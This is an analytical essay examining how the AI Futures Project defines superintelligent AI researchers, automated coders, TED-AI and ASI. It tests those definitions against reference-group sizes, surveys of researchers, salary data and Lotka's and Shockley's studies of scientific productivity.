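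In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even if someone established that a future AI would have an IQ in the thousands, people still wouldn't know what it could do. It might be a collection of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions, with less general intelligence than an ordinary adult. A SIAR couldn't qualify that way, because its rank has to come from doing research well. But "9.3 SD" is no more informative than a very high IQ until someone adds an assumption about what each SD is worth. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 SD above average, a rank of about one in 10⁷⁸⁴, and it is hard to see what anyone could learn about a machine from such a rank.

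### What the parallel Earths have in common

Parallel Earths are meant to supply researchers better than any on the real one. If each Earth has a company with a thousand researchers, it takes about 10¹⁷ Earths to expect one researcher above 9.3 SD. That is far more than the thousand or million Earths in Kokotajlo and Lifland's April speculation about a researcher with ten times better taste than anyone alive. A million such companies would employ a billion researchers, and the best of them would typically be at about 6 SD. With a lognormal distribution and a ratio of 3.25, that person would have about three times the taste of the best real researcher, not ten. Even counting everyone alive, a million Earths with 8 billion people each would have less than 1/10,000 of the people needed. If the April speculation and the 9.3 SD figure describe about the same kind of person, the speculation therefore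 fits a distribution with a fatter tail than the lognormal one.

The footnote doesn't specify what stays the same across the Earths. One option is to keep history fixed until today's researchers were conceived, and vary only their genes and the accidents of their lives. Another is to vary schooling as well, so that some Earths teach mathematics or experimental design much better than ours does.

Even very rare differences in schooling could change whether an AI counts as a SIAR. Suppose one Earth in a million has schools so good that all its researchers are 3 SD better. This hardly affects the top human's percentile, because those Earths supply only about one in 2,000 of the people above 3.1 SD. But they supply nearly everyone above 9.3 SD, about 20,000 times as many as all the ordinary Earths. An AI previously exactly at the threshold would now rank about one in 7 × 10¹⁵, which converts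 to only 8.2 SD. It would no longer count as a SIAR, even though neither it nor any real researcher had changed. No study of real researchers could show whether such Earths belong in the sample.

The field's knowledge probably has to be the same on every Earth. If some Earths were fifty years ahead, an ordinary researcher there could choose today's experiments very well from having read the results in a textbook, and the AI's rank would depend partly on how far ahead the sampled Earths were allowed to be. Keeping knowledge equal is also hard, because an Earth with a researcher at 9 SD would soon know more than the others. The forecaster would have to judge that researcher before her discoveries had spread.

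Hiring is also part of the process, because the company chose the people in a SIAR's reference group. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), the AI Futures Project explicitly defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, if all of them had professional training for the task. It specifies who gets the training partly so that the standard doesn't depend on the size and quality of each profession. The definition doesn't specify how good the training is or what else may differ between Earths.

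A percentile also requires a single order from worst to best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against treating intelligence as a single scale and expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. An AI might propose better experiments than any imagined human and yet misread results that a median researcher would understand. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) helps by comparing the AI's taste with that of a present-day project whose human researchers are all as skilled as the top one. An AI with uneven strengths then gets a single score based on what it contributes, but that score depends on the project. The same AI could rank far higher in a lab that was short of ideas than in one that had trouble interpreting its results.

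An AI might be a better researcher than any human who could exist, on any number of Earths, since brains have limited size and speed and a career lasts only a few decades. Its percentile would then be exactly 100, which is infinitely many SD above the median, so it would pass automatically. Some people may be happy to call an AI superintelligent if it exceeds every possible human, but the gap multiple would not affect the result. The AI would pass even with a multiple of 20, and an AI slightly above the human limit would have the same score as one a thousand times better.

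With unlimited sampling, some imagined researchers could also reach the top ranks by luck. Someone with no research taste who picks at random from ten possible experiments has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of picking the best one twenty times in a row. If the forecaster judged each imagined researcher on twenty choices, people this lucky would be about as common as researchers at the threshold rank. Judging them on hundreds of choices would remove most of the luck, but few human researchers probably get to direct that many large experiments in a career.

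## Which people, which tasks and what speed

The gap between the median and the best person depends on who is in the group. Kokotajlo and Lifland use one company's research staff as the group when defining a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and a whole profession when defining artificial superintelligence (ASI). The December model replaces the profession with trained SAT takers.

### The size of the group

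If ability follows a normal curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

These small differences matter because the threshold is three times as far from the median as the best person is, and each additional SD multiplies a lognormally distributed ability by a constant factor. The table uses the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, which makes each SD worth a factor of about 1.53. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4, which would increase every figure in the last two columns.

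| People in the group | Best member | Threshold | Times the best | Times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 SD | 7.5 SD | 8 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 SD | 9.7 SD | 16 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 SD | 14.6 SD | 61 | 480 |

An AI with 100 times the median researcher's taste would easily meet the threshold when compared with a company's 1,000 researchers, but would have to improve almost fivefold to meet it in a profession of a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland's labour-value version has the same problem, because the ratio of the best researcher to the median also grows with the size of the group.

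The threshold also depends heavily on the company's best researcher. The second-best of 1,000 researchers is typically at about 2.9 SD, so if the best one resigns, the threshold falls from about 61 times the median to about 42 times. An AI could then qualify as superintelligent without having improved. The December simulations avoid this by putting the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, regardless of who works at the company.

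### Hiring cut-offs

Selective hiring raises a company's median but doesn't make its best researcher any better, so the gap between the two shrinks, and so does the lead an AI needs. If the invented lab of ten had hired only the three people who make at least 8 findings a year, its median would be 8 and its best researcher would still make 16. The ratio would be 2 instead of 4, and the threshold would fall from 256 findings a year to 64.

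A larger example shows that a cut-off also separates the labour-value version from the SD version. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a company, their ability is lognormal, each SD is again worth a factor of 1.53, and the company hires the best 1,000. The best applicant is about 3.9 SD above the median applicant, but only about 2.2 SD above the median person hired. An AI would have to be about 26 times as good as the best applicant if the reference group is everyone who applied, but the labour-value version requires only 6.5 times if the group is the hired staff.

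The SD version requires about 13 times with the same staff. It ranks the AI among imaginary people who passed the company's selection, and the best of 1,000 such people is always at about 3.2 SD, however strict the selection. The two versions differ here because the hired staff are only the top end of a lognormal distribution, and the top end has a different shape from the whole.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much harder ASI is than a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) by comparing researchers at a leading AI company with the whole field. They guess that the median machine-learning professional is a bit better than the company's worst researcher. If that worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the gap between the median and the best is nearly twice as large for the field as for the company. ASI is two field gaps above the best human, which is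 nearly four company gaps. A SIAR is already two company gaps above the best human, so the remaining step to ASI is a little under two company gaps, slightly less than the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a SIAR.

They warn that hiring cut-offs may make this calculation inaccurate. The remaining distance could also be longer, because they guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times the taste of the world's median, and they think the factor could be 10. With a factor of 3, the result is about the same. With a factor of 10, the field's gap is nearly three company gaps, and the remaining distance roughly doubles.

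### Everyone who took the SAT

The group matters more for ASI, because the same rule has to apply to every kind of cognitive work. Under the April definition, the threshold would be about 7.5 SD for a specialty with 100 practitioners and about 14.6 SD for a profession with a million members. The AI Futures Project introduced the trained SAT takers in December to remove such differences.

This change raises the threshold for ASI most, compared with the April definition, in the professions that select most strictly. The median research mathematician has passed many rounds of selection and is probably much better at mathematics than a typical SAT taker would be after the same training. Replacing the mathematician with the SAT taker lowers the median, which widens the gap and raises the threshold. In customer support the two medians may be close together, so the threshold would hardly move.

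The December definition replaces the actual median professional but doesn't specify whether it also replaces the best one. If the best human is still someone who actually does the job, the number of practitioners continues to matter, because the best of 100 specialists will usually be less exceptional than the best of a million. If the best human also comes from the imaginary profession, every task has a group of the same size, which fits the stated reason better. But then nobody knows who the best human is, because the person who would have been the world's best tax lawyer, for example, may be working as a dentist.

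The performance of the median SAT taker after training could be measured, unlike that of a researcher from a parallel Earth. Someone could pick SAT takers at random, train them for a job and see how well the middle one does. This is feasible for a job that takes three months to learn, but training people in research mathematics would take most of a decade, and many participants would presumably want to quit.

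### Jobs as a measure of breadth

The December model uses the same set of jobs for ASI and for the milestone before it, the Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines TED-AI as an AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast as the experts and within a factor of 5 on cost. The post's author has since restated the definition in terms of hiring, saying that you would strictly prefer the AI to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience very specific to one job.

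Under the AI Futures Project's full definition, an AI placed in the present day with the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

Allowing preparation time has some of the same effect as leaving aside narrow experience. An AI that has never seen a particular insurer's claims system can spend three months learning it, and can use a large company's money to pay for data, training and software. An AI that is as good as any expert but needs a year to learn the details of each job would fail.

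The compute condition allows so much compute per job that, if every job used the limit, doing all of them at once would take nearly five times the AI compute in the country. A TED-AI could therefore exist while most remote workers kept their jobs because there were too few chips to replace them. But the AI must be able to do *any* 10%, including the tenth that needs the most compute, and it must do so on today's hardware. An AI of the 2030s might fail this test even if the hardware of its own time could run it cheaply.

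The definition by jobs is weaker in one respect than the definition in words, which requires a TED-AI to be at least as good as top human experts. An AI can automate a job by doing it as well as the people who now have it, and most of them aren't top experts. On a stricter reading, automating the job could mean replacing everyone who does it, including the best. The ASI definition doesn't have this problem because it also sets a standard of quality, the twice-the-gap condition, for those 95% of jobs.

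The ASI definition doesn't repeat the allowance for doing 10% of the jobs at a time. Without it, an ASI would have to do nearly all the remote work in the country on one company's resources, a much harder test of efficiency than the one for a TED-AI. The AI Futures Project probably means to carry the allowance over.

### What "virtually all" leaves out

A reader commenting on a later post on the AI Futures Project's blog complained that defining AGI as an AI at least as good as top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks is useless unless someone specifies "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%. The 95% figure in the December definition partly answers the complaint. But the comparison is apt because the last few percent may well be the hardest, and the AI Futures Project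 gives no reason for stopping at 95%.

It also matters whether the 5% refers to workers or occupations. If it refers to workers, an AI could meet the definition in a country with 20 million remote workers while being unable to replace a million of them. That million could include every AI researcher and mathematician in the country. If it refers to occupations, an AI that failed at 20 out of 400 would pass, however many people worked in them. Both readings leave out the cognitive work in jobs that people do in person, such as a nurse's judgment about which patient needs help first.

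Counting jobs can also be much stricter than counting tasks. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks, the AI can do 99% of all tasks, and the tasks it can't do are scattered at random. It can then do every task in only 82% of jobs. To fully automate 95% of jobs, it would need to do about 99.7% of tasks. If its failures were concentrated in a few jobs, a lower share of tasks would be enough. An AI that can't read diagrams reliably might be a long way from TED-AI even if it can do nearly everything else, because many jobs involve some diagram reading.

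### Uneven skills

Combining an AI's lead at law with its lead at engineering requires a common unit. The gap definition uses the distance between the median and the best human at each task. An AI two gaps ahead at both tasks has the same lead at both by this measure, even if the best lawyer is three times as good as the median lawyer and the best engineer is ten times as good as the median engineer.

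The April definition of ASI requires the lead at every task, so an AI that falls short at even one task doesn't qualify. The December definition lets the forecaster ignore the 5% of jobs the AI does worst, but requires the lead at every task in the rest. Neither definition averages the leads. The table shows the difference for three invented AIs in an economy with 20 equally common remote jobs, treating each job as a single task. A lead of −1 means that the AI is only as good as the median professional.

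| Leads over the best human, in gaps | Every job | 95% of jobs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in all 20 jobs | passes | passes | 2 |
| 2 in 19 jobs, −1 in one | fails | passes | 1.85 |
| 10 in 18 jobs, 1.9 in two | fails | fails | 9.2 |

The AI in the last row would transform almost every kind of work, yet it misses the ASI standard by a tenth of a gap in two jobs. It would count as a TED-AI if it met the conditions on compute and preparation, but not if it were slightly worse than the best human in those two jobs. Even then, it could still be a SIAR, since that milestone covers only AI research. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about how uneven AI's abilities will be, an AI could have most of the effects people associate with superintelligence long before any forecaster could record an ASI.

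Averaging has problems too. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss progress multipliers as high as 1,000,000, and suggest reading such a figure as a mixture of domains. AI would make progress 1,000 times faster than people in some, much faster than that in others, and infinitely faster in those where people would never make the discovery. They say this in effect "averages out" to a million. An ordinary average that includes infinity is infinite, so they must mean something else. If the multiplier compares the time a whole research programme takes, the infinitely fast parts take no time, and the overall figure depends on the slow parts. To reach a million, the parts with a multiplier of 1,000 could make up at most a thousandth of the work.

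In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat breadth as a fairly small addition. They expect many of the skills of an AI that is extremely good at AI research to transfer to other fields, especially if a company trains it in environments designed to teach general skills. They estimate that breadth adds about half of the step from SAR to SIAR, or one median-to-best gap. Adding slightly less than a full step for the larger reference group brings the distance from SIAR to ASI to 1.25 steps. They raise this to 1.5 because they expect the returns to research to change along the way. Their 80% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.5 steps. The upper end, equal to 15 gaps, allows for an AI that has great trouble with a few kinds of work.

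### A task with a ceiling

Some tasks have a best possible result. If people have unlimited time to add up a column of figures, the best of them will get every sum right, and no AI can do better. The AI's lead is zero, so addition alone would rule out ASI in the April sense.

When a test has a maximum score, an AI can fail the December procedure's condition on one version of the test and meet it on an easier version. Suppose 40% of people get a perfect score. The AI can at most tie with the best human, who is above the median, so it can't be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. If the test is made easier, so that 60% of people get a perfect score, the median person gets one too. An AI with a perfect score then ties with both the best human and the median human. Both gaps are zero, and twice zero is zero, so the AI meets the condition, as does any other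 system with a perfect score.

Testing whole jobs avoids most of this problem, because few jobs consist only of tasks like addition, where performance has a ceiling. But transcribing a clear recording may be a job with a ceiling, since nobody can improve on a transcript with no mistakes. The 5% allowance can cover some such jobs, but if more than 5% of remote jobs had a ceiling less than two gaps above the best human, no AI could meet the December definition either.

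An AI can't be superintelligent at addition if only accuracy counts, but it can easily qualify if speed counts too. If the median person needs ten seconds for a sum and the best person needs two, the gap is a factor of 5. Two more gaps of that size bring the time down to 0.08 seconds, which is easy for a calculator.

### Thirty times the speed and thirty times the copies

The April milestones for AI research set separate conditions for skill, speed and compute. A superhuman coder (SC), a SAR and a SIAR all have to meet the 30-times conditions. The speed applies to whole tasks, so an AI that writes 30 times faster but has to start again after making mistakes wouldn't qualify. The 5% compute budget is roughly the share that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to spend on automated research at that point.

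A company might stop hiring researchers or dismiss them once AI can do their work, which would make a threshold of 30 times its staff easier to reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this problem by counting the researchers the company would have had without automation, according to their 2025 projections.

They also estimate what the conditions would mean at the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, which in 2027 has computing power equal to 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. With 5% of that, the company could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, each producing about 400 tokens (word fragments) a second. They treat this as equivalent to 50,000 agents that work 30 times as fast as the best humans, so each agent uses about four copies and ten chips' worth of computing power. The agents could do as many tasks as 1.5 million of the best human researchers, but they would have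 to share the company's remaining computing power for their experiments.

Most of a SAR's effect on progress comes from speed and numbers. In one of their estimates, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with the sevenfold gain from making everyone 30 times faster. They multiply it by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then cut the result roughly in half because copies of one AI share blind spots. This gives about 26, close to the progress multiplier of 25 that they adopt for a SAR. The same calculation gives only about 1.2 for AIs that match the best researcher but work at human speed and in human numbers.

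### What changed in December

The December model drops the 30-times conditions and keeps only compute budgets. The company may use 1% of its compute to run a SAR, which must also qualify as an automated coder (AC) using 5%. The AI Futures Project allows more compute for coding because people currently put more labour into coding than into choosing experiments. These budgets still exclude a highly capable AI that needs too much compute to run, but they let the company run a few fast copies or many slow ones.

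| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | SC: 30 times the best coder's speed and 30 times as many agents as researchers, on 5% of compute | AC: as productive alone as the human coders without AI, on 5% of compute |
| SAR | As good as the best researcher, with the same 30-times conditions | Taste equal to a staff of top researchers, on 1% of compute; must also be an AC |
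| SIAR | Two gaps above the best researcher, with the 30-times conditions | Two gaps above the best researcher, with a SAR's budgets; must also be an AC |
| TED-AI | Not used | Can automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| ASI | Two gaps above the best professional at every cognitive task | Two gaps above the best human in 95% of US remote jobs |

The December definition of the AC compares AI working without human coders to human coders working without AI, so human coders may still be very useful when the two are equal. Suppose the AI is far faster than people at most coding tasks but barely adequate at a few. Coding would go much faster than it ever did before if people did those few tasks, but only about as fast as a staff without AI if the AI had to do them too.

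The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the superhuman coder (SC) "similar but somewhat stronger" than the automated coder (AC), which may understate the difference. In the update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI will be making coding about 20 times faster when the AC arrives, and the full model gives 32 times. He and Lifland had guessed about 100 times for the SC.

The AI Futures Project also describes the AC as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reader objected that no company actually faces this choice, and that for a long time either option might ruin the company, so imagining the outcomes wouldn't settle whether the milestone had arrived. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. The forecasters replied to the objection by acknowledging the weaknesses and saying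 the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

The changes make several comparisons between the two forecasts misleading. A takeoff that starts at an AC includes the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough to be an SC, whereas the April forecast counts that time as before takeoff. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated this step separately, starting from an AI that codes at human cost and speed. Lifland's median was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's was 6, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 13.5. AI help would shorten this in calendar time, but the December takeoff would still include some months that the April one leaves out.

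Dates for a SAR aren't comparable either. The April SAR has to be fast and numerous as well as skilled, so the same AI could be a SAR by December's definition but not by April's. The multiplier of 25 can't be applied to the December SAR, because most of it comes from speed and numbers. The step from SAR to SIAR is the most comparable part. Both forecasts define it as two gaps in skill, and in each forecast the speed and compute conditions are the same for SAR and SIAR, although progress from the December SAR may start more slowly.

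The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by also comparing the two models from SC to ASI, so that both start from the same point, but their definitions of ASI still differ. Measuring from the median SAT taker makes ASI harder to reach in selective professions. Ignoring 5% of jobs makes it easier to reach, perhaps much easier if a few kinds of work are very hard to automate. Either effect could be larger, and even this comparison partly reflects the change in definition.

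## How much better the best researchers are than the median

If ability is measured on a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has to be *R*² times as good as the best human researcher, where *R* is the ratio of the best to the median, so any error in *R* is squared. The AI has to be 2.25 times as good as the best researcher if *R* is 1.5, and 2,500 times as good if *R* is 50. Studies of scientists find very different gaps depending on what they count, so neither ratio is absurd.

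### The survey of eight

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked roughly how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. Before seeing the answers, the forecasters guessed a 4x speedup. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x, and the median for experiment selection alone was 3.25x.

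Replacing the guess with the survey result more than doubles the threshold for research skill as a whole, from 16 times the best researcher to 39. Eight answers are little evidence for so large a change. The median of 6.25 is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers in ranked order, which could have been 6 and 6.5, or 2.5 and 10.

The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters, and people in the same social circle may share ideas about what makes research go fast. If they had been a random sample of staff, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would include the median opinion of all staff about 93% of the time. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but would not remove a mistake that most researchers make. All eight were guessing, because none of them has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best person.

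The question also compares two imaginary companies, while the definition depends on the gap between two people, and the gap between companies can be larger or smaller than that. Suppose an experiment has ten steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A median researcher gets each step right 90% of the time, and the best gets it right 99% of the time. A company of median researchers, each doing one step, completes 35% of its experiments properly, and a company of the best completes 90%. The companies differ by a factor of 2.6, although the best researcher is only 10% more likely than the median to get each step right. But if one brilliant person already chooses all the important experiments, giving her a hundred equally brilliant colleagues may add little. The company ratio would then understate how much better she is than the median.

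Dividing 6.25 by 3.25 shows that the best researchers are 1.9 times as good at everything except choosing experiments only if the two kinds of skill multiply and the same respondents are in the middle on both questions. With eight respondents, there is no reason to expect that.

### Twelve answers about the shape of the curve

In the December model, the top researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The AI Futures Project describes this as a ratio of how valuable each researcher's chosen experiments are, per experiment. The forecasters warn that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. For this parameter, some data comes from a later survey of twelve people.

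The twelve answers also allow a rough check of the assumption that taste is lognormal. Suppose a respondent thinks the top researcher has 3.7 times the median's taste and 2.15 times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile. In a company of 1,000, the top researcher is about 3.1 SD above the median, and the 90th percentile is 1.28 SD above it. Each SD then multiplies taste by 1.53, both from the median to the top and from the 90th percentile to the top. The two factors should be equal if taste is lognormal. If taste levelled off among the best researchers, the second factor would be smaller than the first.

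Eli Lifland reported a median ratio of 1.01 for a company with 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one with 100, but warned readers to be very sceptical of the survey. If these figures are right, research taste rises about as steeply near the top as it does over the whole upper half of researchers.

The second figure is puzzling because assuming a smaller company should raise the ratio, but the reported ratio went down. If the company has only 100 researchers, the top one is at about 2.3 SD, much closer to the 90th percentile. The invented respondent's answers would then give a factor of 2.08 per SD near the top and 1.75 over the whole upper half, a ratio of about 1.2. Perhaps someone divided the two numbers the other way round, or the calculation treats the top researcher differently. Either way, the result depends on the assumed size of the company, which is a guess about whom the respondents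 had in mind.

A median near 1 could also come from answers that disagree widely. If six people gave answers implying 0.7 and six gave answers implying 1.3, the median would be 1, but nobody would have described a lognormal distribution. People who have to place the 90th percentile somewhere between the median and the top may also just choose a number that feels evenly spaced. The check can expose answers that clearly don't fit a lognormal, but it is only weak evidence that researchers' taste follows one, and it doesn't test anything beyond the best human.

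### What salaries show

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite pay, arguing that AI companies wouldn't offer their top researchers such large packages unless those researchers were much better than their colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), superstars at the leading labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars a year. Its rough estimates run from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar. The figures for typical lab researchers come from a salary website and those for superstars from news reports.

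But Epoch AI argues that pay could differ this much even if superstars were only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and employers can't replace one excellent person with several good ones. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, or just over 1%, but received far more than 1% more attention than the runner-up. The effect is weaker in jobs like truck driving, where each person can only drive one truck at a time. In American wage data, a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times the median truck driver's pay, while the ratio is 4.2 for actors, whose films can reach any number of people.

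AI research meets both conditions. A better training method improves a model for all its users at once, and a lab can run only so many experiments. In Epoch AI's example, a lab has room for ten large experiments. A superstar would get insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would get the same two insights. The lab needs the superstar to get the third, even though the superstar is only 1.5 times as good.

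The forecasters' own account of research taste leads to the same conclusion. In that account, a researcher with 10% better taste gets as much out of an experiment budget as a colleague would get out of one 10% larger. If she directs experiments costing $1 billion a year, the improvement is worth $100 million a year to the company. If she is a superstar earning $30 million and her colleague earns $1 million, the extra $29 million would pay for itself if her taste were just 3% better. Her taste could also be ten times better, with the company keeping most of the benefit. If the company isn't overpaying, the salary gap shows only that her taste is at least about 3% better.

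Even that lower bound depends on the company paying for research taste. Epoch AI points out that top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. A lab that believes it is racing for an enormous prize may pay more for anyone who slightly improves its chances. It may also be wrong about how much the best researchers matter.

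The superstar effect also weakens what Kokotajlo and Lifland infer about hiring cut-offs from lopsided salaries. If pay rises much faster than skill near the top, salaries will be lopsided even when the best and worst researchers are equally far from the median in skill. Lopsided salaries therefore can't establish that skill is lopsided, though it may be.

The 2025 definition equates skill with the value of labour, but the forecasters measure that value by research progress, so pay is only indirect evidence of *R*. If they used pay as the measure, *R* would depend on the size of the market. A tenfold increase in a lab's experiment budget would also increase the value of a small advantage in taste tenfold, and the threshold for superintelligence would move a long way without any change in the researchers.

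### Counting papers

Scientists' publication records provide much larger samples than surveys of AI staff. Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, counted the entries under each name in two indexes. The 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts* covered practically all current work in chemistry, and he used only the 6,891 people in it whose surnames began with A or B. The index to Felix Auerbach's history of physics up to 1900 listed 1,325 people. Auerbach included only outstanding contributions, so this count took some account of quality.

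In both samples, the number of people with *n* contributions was roughly proportional to 1/*n*², so about a quarter as many people had two contributions as had one, and about a ninth as many had three. The best-fitting exponents were 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. This distribution is a power law, which has a heavier tail than a lognormal distribution.

The table shows the number of contributions at several percentiles, calculated from Lotka's counts, alongside the research taste that the December model assigns to the same percentiles. Every median is 1, so each figure is also a ratio to the median.

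| Percentile | Chemists' papers | Physicists' contributions | Research taste in the December model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90th | 7 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 99th | 31 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 99.9th | 80 | 48 | 3.7 |

If papers measured research ability, the forecasters would have underestimated the gap by more than a factor of ten. But much of the difference comes from who is in each sample. Lotka's count includes anyone who published even a single note on chemistry in ten years, while an AI company hires very selectively. Among the 484 chemists with at least ten papers, the median is 16. The second most prolific chemist wrote 114, about seven times as many, which is close to the survey's 6.25. The agreement is partly luck, since a cut-off at five or twenty papers would give a different ratio.

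The most prolific chemist, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, or about one every eleven days. Lotka suggested treating such cases separately because the papers weren't one person's unaided work. Lotka had credited every joint paper to its senior author, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for the work of everyone in it.

The power law also fits the most productive chemists less well than it fits the great majority. Lotka fitted it only to people with up to 30 papers because the numbers beyond that were too small to be reliable. He remarked that somewhat more people were very productive than the simple inverse-square law predicts. That is true between 11 and 30 papers, where his table has 348 chemists and the law predicts about 262. But the law predicts about 42 chemists with more than 100 papers, roughly ten times the four in his table.

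The physicist William Shockley studied publication rates inside research laboratories, which are closer to an AI company than a whole field such as chemistry is. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he found that some people produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people's speeds differ far less in simpler activities, such as running a mile or speaking.

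Shockley's factor of fifty is the ratio between very productive and very unproductive people, while the definition of a SIAR compares the best researcher with the median. If productivity is distributed symmetrically on a log scale and the factor of fifty spans the whole range, the best researcher is about 7 times as productive as the median, since 7 × 7 is about 50. Silicon Valley's "10x researcher" is ambiguous in the same way, because someone ten times as productive as the worst colleague may be only about three times as productive as the typical one.

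### Why the differences might multiply

According to Zener (1968), Shockley explained the large differences by treating productivity as the product of several essentially independent factors. To publish a good paper, a scientist might need to find a promising problem, design an experiment, carry it out, interpret the result and write it up. Someone who is 44% better than the median at all five would be 6.25 times as productive, without being extraordinary at any of them. This explanation would also support the lognormal assumption. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so productivity would be roughly lognormal if enough factors multiply.

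This is the best theoretical reason to expect research ability to be lognormal, but it only works if the factors are traits of the researcher. Access to equipment, a good supervisor and a fashionable topic can also multiply output. Zener (1970) extended his theory to environmental factors and used Lotka's data to estimate how many there were. The same publication records can therefore be explained by either scientists' traits or their environment.

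### Equal researchers with unequal records

Luck alone creates large differences when successes are rare. Zener describes a typical distribution in which more than a third of a laboratory's staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a major fraction of the papers. Luck could explain why so many published nothing, but not why a few wrote such a large share. If all the staff were equally good, each averaging one paper in four years, and papers came at random, about 37% would still publish nothing, but the luckiest 8% would write only about a quarter of the papers.

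Accumulated advantage can explain that end too. Early success brings funding, students and invitations to collaborate, which make further success more likely. An invented version of Lotka's chemists, all equally able, illustrates this. Each new paper has a 30% chance of coming from a newcomer. Otherwise it comes from an existing author, chosen with probability proportional to the number of papers he already has. The 30% is the number of chemists in the table divided by the number of their papers.

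| Papers | Equally able chemists | Lotka's chemists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 58% |
| 2 | 17% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 or more | 5% | 7% |

Everyone in this model is equally able, yet a few people end up with dozens of papers while most have one. This shows that a heavy-tailed distribution of output is very weak evidence for a heavy-tailed distribution of ability. The model leaves out nearly everything about real careers, and it doesn't show that real chemists were equally able. Lotka himself wrote that the form of such a distribution throws "little or no light" on what causes it.

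Differences in resources can be just as misleading. Suppose two researchers at an AI company each learn something important from one experiment in five. One has enough compute for 50 experiments a year and the other for 5. The first will make about ten discoveries a year and the second about one. A colleague who sees only the discoveries might well call the first a 10x researcher. Managers may have given her more compute because she really was better, but even a slight advantage could have decided who got it.

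Employers' performance measures can also make differences look smaller than they are. A manager who rates staff from 1 to 5 can't record that one is fifty times as good as another, while a count of papers or sales has no upper limit. Some counts produce many more outliers than others. Researchers who study workplace productivity, including Aguinis (2015), have tried to explain when and why some distributions have lighter tails, meaning a smaller proportion of "productivity stars". There may be no single answer to how unequal human performance is, even before anyone tries to separate ability from circumstances.

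### Which of the two the definitions need

Both definitions have to measure researchers' ability, since the 2025 version leaves out compute bottlenecks and the December version ranks researchers by taste. But neither can use a test score, because the forecasters need to know how much more progress a lab would make if a better researcher made its decisions with the same resources. Ten more correct answers on a research exam might mean much more progress or almost none.

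The question in the survey of eight is useful because it holds the company fixed and varies only the researchers' ability, which publication counts can't do. The answers are weaker because respondents have to estimate ability from careers also shaped by luck, compute and position. If they mistook those advantages for ability in their most successful colleague, 6.25 is too high.

The size of the error depends on how much of the variation comes from circumstances. Suppose the person with the best record has 6.25 times the median's output, and ability and circumstances contribute equally to the spread of log output. That person typically has only about 2.5 times the median's ability, because whoever comes first in a large group has usually been lucky as well as good. The most able person in the company will have about 3.7 times the median's ability, but may have an ordinary record. In this case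 *R* should be 3.7, which lowers the threshold from 39 times the best researcher to about 13 times.

Comparing an AI's research output with a human's would count the AI's extra compute as intelligence. A lab that hands over its research to AI will probably let the AI choose nearly all the experiments. The AI will then have more compute than any human researcher ever had, and its luck will mostly even out over thousands of experiments. It could make a hundred times as many discoveries as the best human researcher with only slightly better taste.

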